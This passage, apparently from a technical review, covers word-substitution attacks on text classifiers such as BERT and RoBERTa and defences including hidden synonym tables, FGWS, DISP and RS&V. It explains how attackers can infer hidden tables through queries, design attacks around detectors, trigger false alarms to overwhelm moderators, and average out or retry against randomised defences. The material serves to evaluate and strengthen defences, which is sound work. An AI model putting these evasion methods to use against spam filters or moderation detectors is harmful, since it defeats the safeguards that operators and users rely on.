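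The search is harder for a label-only attacker, because 14 of the other 15 combinations return "positive" and the attacker can't use those answers to distinguish "slick" from "shrewd". The attacker can still try the remaining combinations one by one, which takes at most 15 more queries, or about 8 on average if the order is random.

The difference in queries between the two attackers grows quickly with the length of the text. With $n$ replaceable words and $m$ candidates for each, the greedy search needs at most $1 + nm$ queries, while trying every combination needs up to $(m+1)^n - 1$. For $n = 2$ and $m = 3$, these limits are 7 and 15 queries. For the earlier case of ten replaceable words with ten candidates each, they are 101 and about 26 billion. These figures overstate the protection the hidden table gives against label-only attackers, who have more efficient methods than trying every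 combination. They also slightly overstate how well the greedy search works. It always finds the best combination in the example because the words contribute independently, but it can miss the best combination in a real network.

The defender could enlarge the table. If it also mapped "slick" to "smart", no combination would score below 1.1. If it then mapped "emotional" to "touching", all 16 combinations would score 2.2 and the classifier would be perfectly robust on them, but it would classify a review as positive even when its writer meant "shrewd and stirring" as a complaint. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in their tests. Accuracy under attack began to fall as they raised $\delta$ above 0.5, which they attributed to groups that mixed different meanings.

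The example simplifies SEM by keeping the classifier's weights the same after adding the table. SEM trains the classifier on the encoder's output, which would change the numbers but would not add words to any group.

### Whether the table can count as a secret

Relying on attackers not knowing the table goes against Kerckhoffs' principle. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. They accept that hiding a design can slow an attacker down, but warn against making it the main protection, because the defender then has no reliable way to tell a sound system from one that nobody has examined.

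The principle allows a secret key that meets two conditions set by Carlini and colleagues. The key must be easy to replace, with an efficient algorithm to generate a new one after a leak, and attackers must not be able to extract it through queries. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that a defence adds to the network's output. An attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can recover the vector by subtracting that output from what the system returns.

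A table built from public resources does badly on the first condition. The vectors, the word frequencies and the values of $k$ and $\delta$ determine its contents. Wang and colleagues tried $k$ from 5 to 15 and $\delta$ from 0 to 1.2. With $\delta$ in steps of 0.05, those ranges give 11 × 25 = 275 possible tables, and an attacker could build them all. WordNet leaves the defender even fewer choices because its synonyms are already grouped. A company that counted word frequencies in its private messages would rank the words somewhat differently and so get a somewhat different table, but "smart" and "clever" would probably still share a group.

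The defender could shuffle the dictionary with a secret random seed and use the order of the visits as a key. There are far more orders than an attacker could try. The ordering experiment showed that a full shuffle weakens the defence, but a shuffle that left the most frequent words in place might weaken it only a little. The defender would also have to retrain the classifier for each new key. And because the defence only works if the table groups synonyms together, a new table will resemble the old one, whereas a new cryptographic key does not resemble the key it replaces.

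The table fails the second condition outright if the system returns scores. An attacker can put each dictionary word in turn into the same position in a fixed text, then sort the words by the score returned. Words with the same representative give the network identical input, so they get identical scores. Words with different representatives will seldom get exactly the same score, and a second text can settle doubtful cases. For a dictionary of 50,000 words, this takes about 50,000 queries, as many as TextFooler used on some 44 film reviews. Rounding the scores makes the sorting less reliable, and returning only labels makes it much slower.

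The attacker in the two-word example did not need to finish this exercise, because the pair that got past the table was not in it. Keeping the table secret does not protect words that the table does not change.

### The case for keyed defences

Defences that rely on a real key deserve more credit than this. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) point out that no cryptographic algorithm is secure without a secret. They argue that a defender has no advantage over an attacker who knows everything, and they doubt that defences designed for that situation will find much practical use. Many classifiers also run on protected servers or special chips, where outsiders can see the outputs but not the inner workings.

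Taran and colleagues' own defence, which is for images, shuffles the pixels according to a secret key before they reach the classifier. Everything except the key is public. The key must be random and independent of the training data, so that nobody can learn it from public material. It should have at least as much entropy as the input, to rule out guessing, and no two classifiers may share one. They acknowledge that an attacker who could see the shuffled image would easily recover the key, so they assume that attackers cannot see it.

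AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, address Carlini and colleagues' two conditions. They state that the defender can replace the key by retraining the model, and they tested whether an attacker could find it. One version of their defence shuffles the 48 colour values in each block of 4 × 4 pixels, which gives $48!$ possible keys, or about $10^{61}$. Their attacker, who had the model's weights and the algorithm, started from a random key and kept any change that improved the model's accuracy. Adversarial images made with the resulting key succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An attacker who trained a substitute model with a different key succeeded 5.07 per cent of the time.

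A large number of keys is not enough, however. A second version inverts a secret half of the 48 values, which allows about $3 \times 10^{13}$ keys, but the same search beat it 77.76 per cent of the time. A third version encrypts the chosen values instead of inverting them. There are just as many ways to choose the values, but the search succeeded only 3.27 per cent of the time. This is probably because a partly correct guess improves accuracy when the defence only inverts values, so the attacker can work towards the key in small steps.

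With blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the inverting version has more than $10^{229}$ keys. An attack that estimates its direction from the model's outputs still succeeded on 98.24 per cent of the images without the correct key, so it exploited a weakness that the key did not protect against.

Synonym tables resemble the inverting version. Each query gives the attacker a little information about the groups, and the words outside the table are open to attack whatever the secret is. The strongest results for keyed defences come from transformations that make the input unusable without the key. A synonym table cannot do that because it has to keep the meaning of the text. The image results also come from the designers' own adaptive tests, which have a poor record.

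Keeping the table hidden can still make practical sense. A company that runs a spam filter on its own servers can return only a label, limit the number of queries per account and rebuild the table now and then, each of which makes an attack harder. Carlini and colleagues also allow a defence to use randomness drawn afresh for every query, provided its distribution is public. Defences that pick synonyms at random try to use this allowance.

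### Testing a hidden set

A hidden set needs three tests, each with a different assumption about what the attacker knows. All three should use the same permitted replacements. The tester should choose replacements that keep the meaning of the text, without looking at the defender's table, because a defender cannot limit which synonyms an attacker considers. Human judges can reasonably be asked whether "slick and emotional" means the same as "clever and moving", but the tester should not exclude that phrase just because it is missing from the table.

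In the first test, the attacker knows the rule but not the set. For SEM, the attacker knows that the defence groups synonyms by their distance in a vector space, but doesn't have the table. A serious attacker would build several likely tables with different settings and first try replacements that fall outside the original word's group in most of them. The published test of SEM is weaker because none of its three attacks used the rule. In the two-word example, a score-reading attacker succeeds within 7 queries even without this preparation, and a label-only attacker needs at most 15 further queries.

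The second test lets the attacker use queries to infer the set before attacking. The tester should report how many queries this took, how much of the table the attacker recovered and what the accuracy under attack was afterwards. The attacker can reuse what it learns on many texts, because the groups stay the same. Once the attacker knows the groups in the example, the 16 combinations shrink to 4 different inputs, so a label-only attacker needs at most 3 further queries. The reduction is far larger on longer texts. Suppose ten words have ten candidates each, and on average seven of the ten share a group with the original word. Leaving those out reduces the number of combinations from $11^{10}$ to $4^{10}$, about 25,000 times fewer.

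In the third test, the tester gives the attacker the table. The resulting accuracy is the figure to quote as the defence's robustness, because it does not depend on the table staying secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy under attack is 80 per cent when the attacker knows only the rule, 58 per cent after the attacker has used 50,000 queries to infer the table, and 55 per cent when the attacker has the table itself. Secrecy then accounts for 25 of the 80 points, and an attacker with enough queries can remove 22 of those 25 without a leak. If the first and last figures were almost equal, the defender could publish the table with almost no loss of accuracy under attack.

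An attacker with the table can always ignore it, so accuracy under attack should never be higher in the leaked test than in the other two. If it is, the attack is badly built. Counting an example as correct only if the classifier gets it right in all three tests corrects for this.

The defender can also use the leaked test to check whether the secret is replaceable in practice. The defender builds a new table, retrains the classifier and runs it on the adversarial texts that beat the old one. If most of those texts still work, changing the table has gained the defender almost nothing. In the example, a new table that sends "slick" to "smart" would give "slick and emotional" a score of 1.1, and the attacker would have to start again. Passing this check is only a minimum, because it is a static test of the new system, and the attacker should then get the new table too.

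## Frequency-guided word substitution before and after the attacker can query it

SEM cancels altered words without trying to find them, while other defences look for signs of tampering. These detectors work alongside an ordinary classifier without retraining it, and the operator decides whether to discard flagged texts, repair them or pass them to a human moderator. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, recommend discarding them when a company classifies reviews to learn what its customers think. A doctored review is not evidence of customers' opinions, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

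Researchers report a detector's true-positive rate, the share of adversarial texts it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary texts it flags by mistake.

### Rare words as a warning sign

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) detects word-substitution attacks by relying on their tendency to replace words with rarer ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) attacked film-review classifiers and counted how often each replaced word and its substitute occurred in the training data. When they used PWWS to attack RoBERTa on IMDB, the typical replaced word occurred about 1,000 times and its substitute about 80 times.

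The attack does not seem to need substitutes that are rarer than the words they replace. The frequency gap between the two was largest for a baseline that picks words and their WordNet synonyms at random, without querying the classifier. On IMDB, the gap was 1.6 standard deviations for this baseline and 1.0 for PWWS. The rarity therefore seems to come mostly from the synonym lists, because most synonyms of a common word are less common. On SST-2, the gap for PWWS fell to 0.4 once Mozes and colleagues excluded substitutes that never occurred in the training data.

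FGWS undoes the habit by replacing rare words with frequent ones. Write $\phi(w)$ for the natural logarithm of the number of times that word $w$ occurs in the training data. For each word with $\phi(w)$ below a threshold $\delta$, FGWS collects a set of synonyms $S(w)$ from WordNet and from the word's nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors. It then picks the most frequent,

$$w' = \arg\max_{v \in S(w)} \phi(v),$$

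and makes the swap if $w'$ is more frequent than $w$. Let $X'$ be the rewritten text, $y$ the label that the classifier gave the original text $X$, and $f_y$ its confidence in that label. FGWS flags $X$ as adversarial if

$$f_y(X) - f_y(X') > \gamma.$$

In one SST-2 example, PWWS attacked the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". It replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and RoBERTa labelled the result negative with 56.3 per cent confidence. FGWS put both original words back, and RoBERTa labelled the text positive with 99.9 per cent confidence. Confidence in the negative label fell by about 56 points, so FGWS flagged the text as adversarial. FGWS could recover the exact words because PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, one of FGWS's two sources of replacement words.

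### Results on texts made in advance

Mozes and colleagues ran a static test, with $\gamma$ chosen so that FGWS flagged at most 10 per cent of unaltered validation texts. The table gives, in per cent, RoBERTa's accuracy on the altered texts before and after each defence rewrote them, and the share of successful attacks that FGWS flagged.

| Data | Attack | No defence | DISP | FGWS | Flagged by FGWS |
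|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | PWWS | 41.0 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| IMDB | Genetic algorithm | 47.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 65.6 |
| SST-2 | Genetic algorithm | 40.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 57.0 |

FGWS achieved its best F1 score, 91.4 per cent, on IMDB, against a simpler attack that picks words at random and replaces each with its most damaging synonym. Mozes and colleagues had used the same attack to tune $\delta$. Rewriting unaltered texts changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +1.0 points across three kinds of network.

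The F1 scores are calculated as if half of all texts were adversarial, which would be unusual in practice. At the rates measured for PWWS on IMDB, if 100 texts in 10,000 were adversarial, FGWS would flag 76 of them, along with about 920 of the 9,900 ordinary texts (a false-positive rate of 9.3 per cent). About 12 in 13 alarms would therefore be false. The operator can raise $\gamma$ to reduce false alarms, but FGWS then misses more attacks.

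DISP, the rival defence in the table, comes from *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). One BERT network marks each word as altered or unaltered. A second uses the two words on either side of each word marked as altered to estimate the vector of the word that belongs there. DISP then replaces the altered word with the word whose vector is nearest to that estimate.

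Zhou and colleagues also used a static test, and it was mild. They made 50 randomly altered versions of each text and kept one that changed the undefended BERT's label, if there was one. On IMDB, swapping words for near neighbours lowered accuracy only from 94.3 to 86.2 per cent, and DISP raised it to 93.5. Yet DISP had found only 21 per cent of the altered words. Some texts probably recovered because DISP changed other words, which can easily undo an attack that barely succeeded.

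FGWS's static scores also depend on which words the attack uses. Yoo and colleagues tested it on BERT and AG's News with the false-positive rate fixed at 10 per cent. FGWS detected 91.0 per cent of PWWS texts, but only 64.3 per cent of BAE texts and 63.8 per cent of texts from a version of TextFooler with stricter similarity rules. They attribute the lower detection rates to FGWS's reliance on rare words.

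FGWS does not work against typos. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) omits FGWS's scores on TextBugger because FGWS cannot find synonyms for some misspelt words. FGWS is still a common baseline for word-level attacks, as in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

### The same detector in a re-run test

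Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, let the attacker query FGWS, which they used as a baseline for their own detector. Their detector substitutes synonyms at random. They tested a convolutional network trained on AG's News against five attacks: PWWS, TextFooler, a genetic algorithm, a particle-swarm search (PSO) and the label-only attack HLA.

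The first test was static and used 1,000 texts. The second repeated the attacks against the classifier and detector together. Both tests score the whole system, counting the classifier's original label if FGWS raises no alarm and its label for the rewritten text if FGWS does.

The undefended network's accuracy under TextFooler is 24.8 per cent in the paper's static results and 34.8 in its re-run results. The other four undefended figures match, so one of the two TextFooler figures is probably a misprint. The static results' average of 36.8 fits 24.8 but not 34.8. The table below shows both versions, with accuracies in per cent and gains over the undefended network in percentage points.

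| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, re-run | Gain, static | Gain, re-run | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 32.6 | 4.7 | 86% |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 38.7 | 8.3 | 79% |
| PSO | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 6.3 | 84% |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 38.1 | 9.0 | 76% |
| TextFooler, using 24.8 | 24.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 25.9 | 51% |
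| TextFooler, using 34.8 | 34.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 42.7 | 15.9 | 63% |
| Mean, using 24.8 | 36.8 | 77.1 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 10.8 | 73% |
| Mean, using 34.8 | 38.8 | 77.1 | 47.6 | 38.4 | 8.8 | 77% |

FGWS loses roughly three quarters of its gain by either figure. Leaving out TextFooler raises the loss to 81 per cent. HLA removed 76 per cent of the gain using only labels, so hiding the confidence scores would not have protected FGWS.

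Part of the static gain may have had little to do with word frequency. In a separate experiment on the same kind of network and news items, Wang, Xiong and He randomly masked 40 per cent of the words in TextFooler's adversarial texts, and the network classified about half of the texts correctly again. In the static test, FGWS recovered about 78 per cent of the accuracy that TextFooler had removed. Its advantage over random masking is therefore much smaller than its advantage over no defence.

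DISP averaged 76.0 per cent in the static test, about a point less than FGWS. Wang, Xiong and He left it out of the re-run test because running every attacker query through DISP's extra networks would take a lot of computation. DISP therefore has only a static score, and the FGWS results are a reason not to rely on that score.

### What an attack designed for FGWS could do

Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks may have got past FGWS by using only frequent words. They publish no word counts for the re-run texts, but this explanation fits the other evidence. Mozes and colleagues give an example in which the genetic algorithm changed an IMDB review's label from negative to positive by replacing "old" with "ancient". "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training data, too often for FGWS to replace it.

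Nobody had redesigned the five attacks around FGWS, so they could find frequent words only by trial and error. An adaptive attack could use word counts from any large collection of similar texts to drop rare candidates from the start.

The attacker could also run its own copy of FGWS, which always makes the same swaps and uses public word lists. It would then look for edits that make the classifier wrong both before and after the rewriting. FGWS's own swaps sometimes cause the error. In one unaltered IMDB review, it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" just before the words "recommend this dvd". This and several other swaps changed RoBERTa's label from positive, at 99.4 per cent confidence, to negative, at 50.1 per cent. If the system uses the label for the rewritten text, an attacker can plant words that FGWS will replace with misleading ones.

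Restricting an attack to frequent words weakens it. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues required every substitute to be as frequent as the word it replaced. They found that the attacks became substantially weaker because they had fewer candidates, but the paper gives no figures. Their rule is stricter than the attacker needs, since a substitute can be much rarer than the original and still be above $\delta$, as "ancient" was. Some of the 9 to 11 points that FGWS kept in the re-run test may come from this shortage of candidates, and an attack designed against FGWS would show how much.

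An adaptive attack on a different detector can't replace one designed against FGWS. Yoo and colleagues built an adaptive attack against their own detector, which flags texts whose internal representations are unusual for their class. The attack kept changing words after the label had flipped, to move the text further into the wrong class. Their detector did worse against it, but FGWS did slightly better, probably because the longer search introduced more rare words.

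### Attacks that raise false alarms

An attacker can also try to make the detector useless. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website where a classifier checks each post, a detector checks the posts that pass, and a human moderator reviews anything the detector flags. The attack alters a post so that the detector flags it while the classifier still labels it correctly. If this happens often enough, the moderators waste time and the company may stop trusting the detector or switch it off, which would make ordinary attacks easier.

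The attack can query both the classifier and the detector and read their confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn to find the one the classifier relies on most, then uses BERT to suggest words to insert beside it. If a suggestion triggers the detector and leaves the classifier's label unchanged, the attack stops. Otherwise it inserts the word that changes the detector's score most and goes on to the next position. The additions can be very small, such as changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" in one film review.

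Rusert tested three detectors on four datasets. The share of texts correctly left unflagged fell most for FGWS, by an average of 62 percentage points. On IMDB with one small classifier, FGWS's share fell from 86.5 to 9.1 per cent. The average fall was 39 points for both WDR, which measures how deleting a word changes the classifier's scores, and UAPAD, which checks whether a fixed disturbance changes the label. The classifiers became 3 to 8 points more accurate, because the attack rejects any word that would make them wrong.

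Rusert explains the FGWS result by saying that FGWS doesn't replace frequent words or words without synonyms. That would explain missed attacks better than false alarms, which require FGWS to replace something. The alarm threshold, $\gamma$, is a likelier cause. Rusert set it to 0.05, so the attack only had to find an insertion after which FGWS's rewriting lowered the classifier's confidence by more than five percentage points.

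Whether these alarms are false is debatable, since somebody did alter the text. Rusert counts them as errors because the alteration didn't fool the classifier. Either way, they create the same extra work for moderators. In a small study, three people who could see both systems' labels judged whether texts had been modified to trick the classifier. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 41 per cent of 40 RedHerring texts, compared with 67 per cent of 40 PWWS texts and 87 per cent of 40 unaltered ones.

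Rusert tried two remedies. The first was to retrain WDR on RedHerring texts. When Rusert repeated the attack, WDR's accuracy on short film reviews was only 5 to 9 points higher than before retraining and never exceeded 16.4 per cent.

The second is a confidence check, which overrules an alarm if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a limit. This confidence is usually low after ordinary attacks but high after RedHerring. With a limit of about 0.9 on AG's News, FGWS's accuracy rose from 34.9 to 82.6 per cent on RedHerring texts but fell from 96.8 to 88.9 per cent on PWWS texts.

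Both figures for the confidence check come from texts made before the check existed, so this was another static test. A RedHerring attacker who knew about the check could look for insertions that lower the classifier's confidence without changing its correct prediction. In two of Rusert's five published examples, the classifier's confidence was already below 0.9, at 0.58 and 0.83.

The check also gives ordinary attackers a way past the detector. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) made attacks continue until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label reached 0.9. Human judges rated the resulting SST-2 texts almost as close in meaning to the originals as those from normal attacks (3.90 against 3.96 out of 5). FGWS alone caught 61.8 per cent of the texts from the extended version of TextFooler on SST-2, compared with 62.9 per cent for the normal version. With the confidence check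 set at 0.9, the system would overrule almost all of those alarms.

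## Random synonym substitution at prediction time

FGWS always makes the same swaps, so an attacker can run a copy of it and design an attack around them. Wang, Xiong and He designed a detector, Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V), that draws new swaps at random for every text. In a test where the attacker could query the detector, FGWS lost most of its gain and RS&V lost almost none.

RS&V has a synonym set for each word, which combines its WordNet synonyms with up to six neighbours among the counter-fitted GloVe vectors. When a text $x$ arrives, RS&V copies it, picks words at random and replaces each with a random member of its set. It replaces up to 60 per cent of the words in a news item and 80 per cent in a film review. It skips the most frequent words, because replacing "a" or "the" does nothing against attacks and harms ordinary texts. RS&V does this 25 times, which gives the rewrites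 $x_1$ to $x_{25}$. The classifier scores each one, and RS&V adds up the scores and picks the label with the highest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{25} z_y(x_i),$$

where $z_y$ is the network's raw score for label $y$, before it becomes a confidence between 0 and 1. If $\hat{y}$ differs from the label that the classifier gives $x$ itself, RS&V flags the text as adversarial. It returns $\hat{y}$ in either case, so an attacker who only wants a wrong label can ignore the direct prediction and has to beat the total over the rewrites.

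In one published example, TextFooler altered a news item about a security flaw in web browsers. A convolutional network labelled the original as science and technology with 99.0 per cent confidence, and the altered version as world news with 54.2 per cent. RS&V's rewrites did not restore the original wording, and one contained the phrase "blue users at risk", but their pooled label was science and technology, with 93.6 per cent confidence.

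RS&V lowered this network's accuracy on unaltered AG's News texts only from 92.1 to 91.3 per cent. The table gives its accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Attack | RS&V, static | RS&V, re-run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 84.1 | 83.3 | −0.8 |
| PWWS | 85.1 | 81.4 | −3.7 |
| PSO | 86.8 | 84.8 | −2.0 |
| TextFooler | 86.0 | 85.0 | −1.0 |
| HLA | 88.1 | 89.4 | +1.3 |

The re-run test covered one network and one dataset, and all five attacks use synonyms. Most misspelt words have no entry in either of RS&V's synonym sources, so RS&V would probably leave a typo in place in all 25 rewrites.

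*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* introduced a simpler method, RSE, in 2020. RSE swaps in random synonyms during training, so the classifier learns from a different rewrite of each text in every pass over the data. At prediction time, RSE rewrites the text once and the classifier labels that rewrite. The test re-ran three standard attacks against the defended models on 1,000 texts per dataset. PWWS was the strongest attack against the undefended models. With RSE, a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS rose from 13.5 to 81.2 per cent on IMDB, from 67.5 to 89.9 on AG's News and from 28.8 to 62.6 on Yahoo! Answers.

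### Few adversarial texts, or a search that misses them

Wang, Xiong and He guess that RS&V resisted attack because its uncertainty at each step makes it harder for the attacker to find good substitutions, but they did not test this. If they are right, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because an attack can miss adversarial texts.

RS&V may really have removed most of them. When it replaces an attacker's word with a random synonym, it often undoes the effect of the attacker's substitution. Suppose a substitute lowers the confidence in the correct label by 0.30 if it stays in the text, but has no effect if RS&V replaces it. If RS&V replaces it in 60 per cent of the rewrites, the average drop is only 0.12. The attacker then needs more substitutions to change the label, and some texts may not offer enough effective ones.

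The other possibility is that adversarial texts still exist but the attack can't find them through the noise. The same text gets a different score each time the attacker submits it, so chance can make a useless substitution look useful or a damaging one look harmless. The noise also makes word rankings less reliable, and Jin and colleagues found that using a random ranking alone raised BERT's accuracy under attack by 57 points.

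A simple check is to compare the re-run attack with old texts made against the undefended model. An attacker who can query the defence could submit the old texts instead, so a good re-run attack should do at least as well. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reports both scores for four kinds of rewriting, using BERT and SST-2. The synonym version replaces a random 25 per cent of the words once, without pooling. The others insert random neutral adverbs, replace part of the sentence with a language model's suggestion, or translate the text into another language and back. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

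| Rewriting | TextFooler, static | TextFooler, re-run | BERT-Attack, static | BERT-Attack, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 36.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Random synonyms | 59.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 68.5 |
| Random adverbs | 54.9 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 61.0 |
| Language-model suggestions | 57.2 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 59.5 |
| Back-translation | 76.6 | 36.0 | 54.1 | 8.5 |

With random synonym substitution, the classifier was 35.2 per cent accurate on texts BERT-Attack had generated earlier, but 68.5 per cent accurate when the attack was re-run and could query the defence. Nearly half of the re-run score therefore comes from the attack failing to find adversarial texts that already existed. The gap remained when Wang, Bao and colleagues retrained the classifier on rewritten texts, although it reversed when the defence used random adverbs instead of synonyms.

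Back-translation, by contrast, was the best of the four against TextFooler's old texts but gave no protection in the re-run test. Wang, Bao and colleagues say this is because the translation network is itself open to attack. Another reason may be that translation programs usually return the same output for the same input, so the attacker's scores contain no noise.

RS&V's own results show no such warning sign. Four of the five attacks did slightly better when they could query RS&V, and HLA's 1.3-point loss is small enough to be due to chance. This isn't conclusive, since a re-run attack can do better than the old texts and still miss many that would work better.

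### Which draw counts

Random defences also complicate the scoring. An attack stops as soon as it gets a wrong label, but the same text may get the right label on the next draw. If an attack tries 1,000 candidate texts, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of being mislabelled, it has an 86 per cent chance of "succeeding" with a text that the system labels correctly 998 times in 1,000.

Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, measured how well attacks on a randomised defence still work when it draws new random samples. Their defence, Sample Shielding, classifies random samples of a text's words and takes a majority vote. They gave the attacker a private copy of the shielded classifier, which used 30 samples per vote, each containing 30 per cent of the words. When TextFooler attacked BERT on 100 IMDB reviews, accuracy was 18 per cent on the samples drawn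 as each search ended, but 80 per cent when they submitted the finished texts to the real system, which drew new samples.

Attackers who knew about the shield also did worse than attackers who didn't. With this knowledge, TextFooler's success rate on IMDB fell from 25 to 5 per cent against an LSTM and from 19 to 6 per cent against BERT. The informed attacks probably stopped too early, when a vote happened to misclassify a text with few changes. Rusert and Srinivasan count the drop as a strength, because the shield misleads the attacker. But an informed attacker can ignore the shield and attack an undefended copy, so the higher success rates are the better guide to the shield's robustness.

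A tester should therefore score finished texts on draws that the search did not use, and report this result alongside the one from the search. Wang, Xiong and He give one re-run figure per attack for RS&V, but don't say which draw it comes from.

### Averaging out the noise

An attacker can reduce the noise by submitting each candidate several times and averaging the scores. This technique comes from image classification, where it is called Expectation over Transformation. Athalye and colleagues used the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate which direction to follow by averaging gradients over random draws. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) applies the same reasoning to speech and warns that a random defence can hide adversarial examples without removing them.

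Text attacks that read only scores have no gradient to average, but they can average the scores themselves. Write $F_Y(x; r)$ for the confidence in the correct label when the defence makes the random choices $r$. After $m$ submissions of the same candidate, the attacker uses

$$\bar{F}_Y(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F_Y(x; r_j), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score. The search otherwise works as before. It ranks words by their averaged importance, keeps the substitution with the lowest averaged confidence and stops only when the average favours a wrong label.

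The number of draws needed rises with the square of the precision. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the attacker wants a standard error of 0.025, each candidate needs $(0.2/0.025)^2 = 64$ draws. The table shows how reliably the attacker can rank two candidates whose true scores differ by 0.1, assuming normally distributed noise. The last column multiplies the number of draws per candidate by 1,134, the average number of queries TextFooler needed per IMDB review.

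| Draws per candidate | Standard error | Chance of picking the better candidate | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 64% | 1,134 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 79% | 5,670 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 92% | 18,144 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 99.8% | 72,576 |

This takes many queries but is feasible for a tester who runs the classifier on a private machine. The attacker can reduce the number by giving every candidate a few draws, then giving more only to the most promising ones. With 50 candidates for a word, 64 draws each would take 3,200 queries, while four draws each, followed by 64 more for the best five, would take 520.

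RS&V should take fewer queries to attack in this way than a defence with a single rewrite, because it pools 25 rewrites. If one rewrite's score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 has a standard deviation of 0.04, and three queries per candidate are enough for a standard error below 0.025. The defender does much of the averaging computation, since the classifier processes 26 texts per query. But RS&V also shrinks the differences the attacker is trying to measure. If it reduces a difference of 0.1 to 0.04, the attacker needs 16 queries per candidate for the same 99.8 per cent reliability.

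A tester could decide between the two explanations by running this attack with increasing numbers of draws and scoring the finished texts on fresh draws. If accuracy kept falling, the noise had been keeping the attack from finding adversarial texts. If accuracy levelled off near 80 per cent well after the scores had become precise, that would be good evidence that this kind of search can find few adversarial texts against RS&V, though a different search might still find more.

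### The published test on text

The published tests of RS&V and RSE did not include an averaging attack. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (Swenor and Kalita, 2022) describes a related defence that randomly corrects, replaces or deletes words, and tests it only on stored texts.

The closest test is by Wang, Bao and colleagues, who attacked their own defence. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021), an earlier version of their work, introduced random synonyms partly to "perplex" the attacker's search. The complete system uses a detector to pick out suspicious texts and applies the random synonyms only to those. They modified TextFooler and BERT-Attack to average five random draws per candidate and tested the modified attacks on four datasets.

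Accuracy under attack fell in all eight comparisons, by between 1.9 and 7.4 points. On SST-2 it fell from 72.3 to 65.8 per cent under TextFooler and from 65.1 to 59.3 under BERT-Attack. Wang, Bao and colleagues call the effect limited and treat it as further proof that randomisation works. They argue that averaging helps much more with images, where it recovers a usable gradient and the attacker has an endless range of small changes to choose from. A text has a finite number of permitted substitutions, and too few may survive random rewriting for the attacker to find one within a reasonable number of queries.

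That argument could be right, but five draws are too few to support it. Averaging five draws reduces the standard error only by a factor of 2.2, and Wang, Bao and colleagues did not test whether accuracy kept falling with more draws. Their static results also suggest that the averaging attack was weak. BERT-Attack's old texts reduced accuracy on SST-2 to 35.2 per cent against random synonyms, while the averaging version reduced it only to 59.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the old texts were tested against random synonyms without the detector. Still, an attacker who started from the old texts and then averaged would probably do better than either attack alone.

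Text benchmarks discourage attacks that use many queries. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) argues for limits on the attacker because almost no model stays accurate under large-scale queries, which makes such attacks unfair to defenders. A limit makes sense for a company that can count the queries from each account, but it is a poor way to measure what the classifier can withstand, since it excludes the attacks that need more queries because of the noise. An attacker with a similar classifier and the same public synonym lists can also average over random substitutions on that classifier, without querying the defended one.

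Randomized defences have done worse on images. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested three defences that randomly alter an image before classification. All three could resist attackers who did not know about them but failed against attacks that accounted for the randomness. More randomness forced these attacks to take more steps or make larger changes. Larger changes may be harder to hide in a text, where every substitution can damage the meaning.

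### Repeated tries

An attacker who needs only one success can also turn the randomness to advantage. If the defence mislabels a text with probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance of at least one wrong label in $n$ submissions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $n = 20$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. The attacker does not have to improve the text or read any scores. A spammer who sends the same message to many people makes these repeated attempts automatically, and about a tenth of the copies get through.

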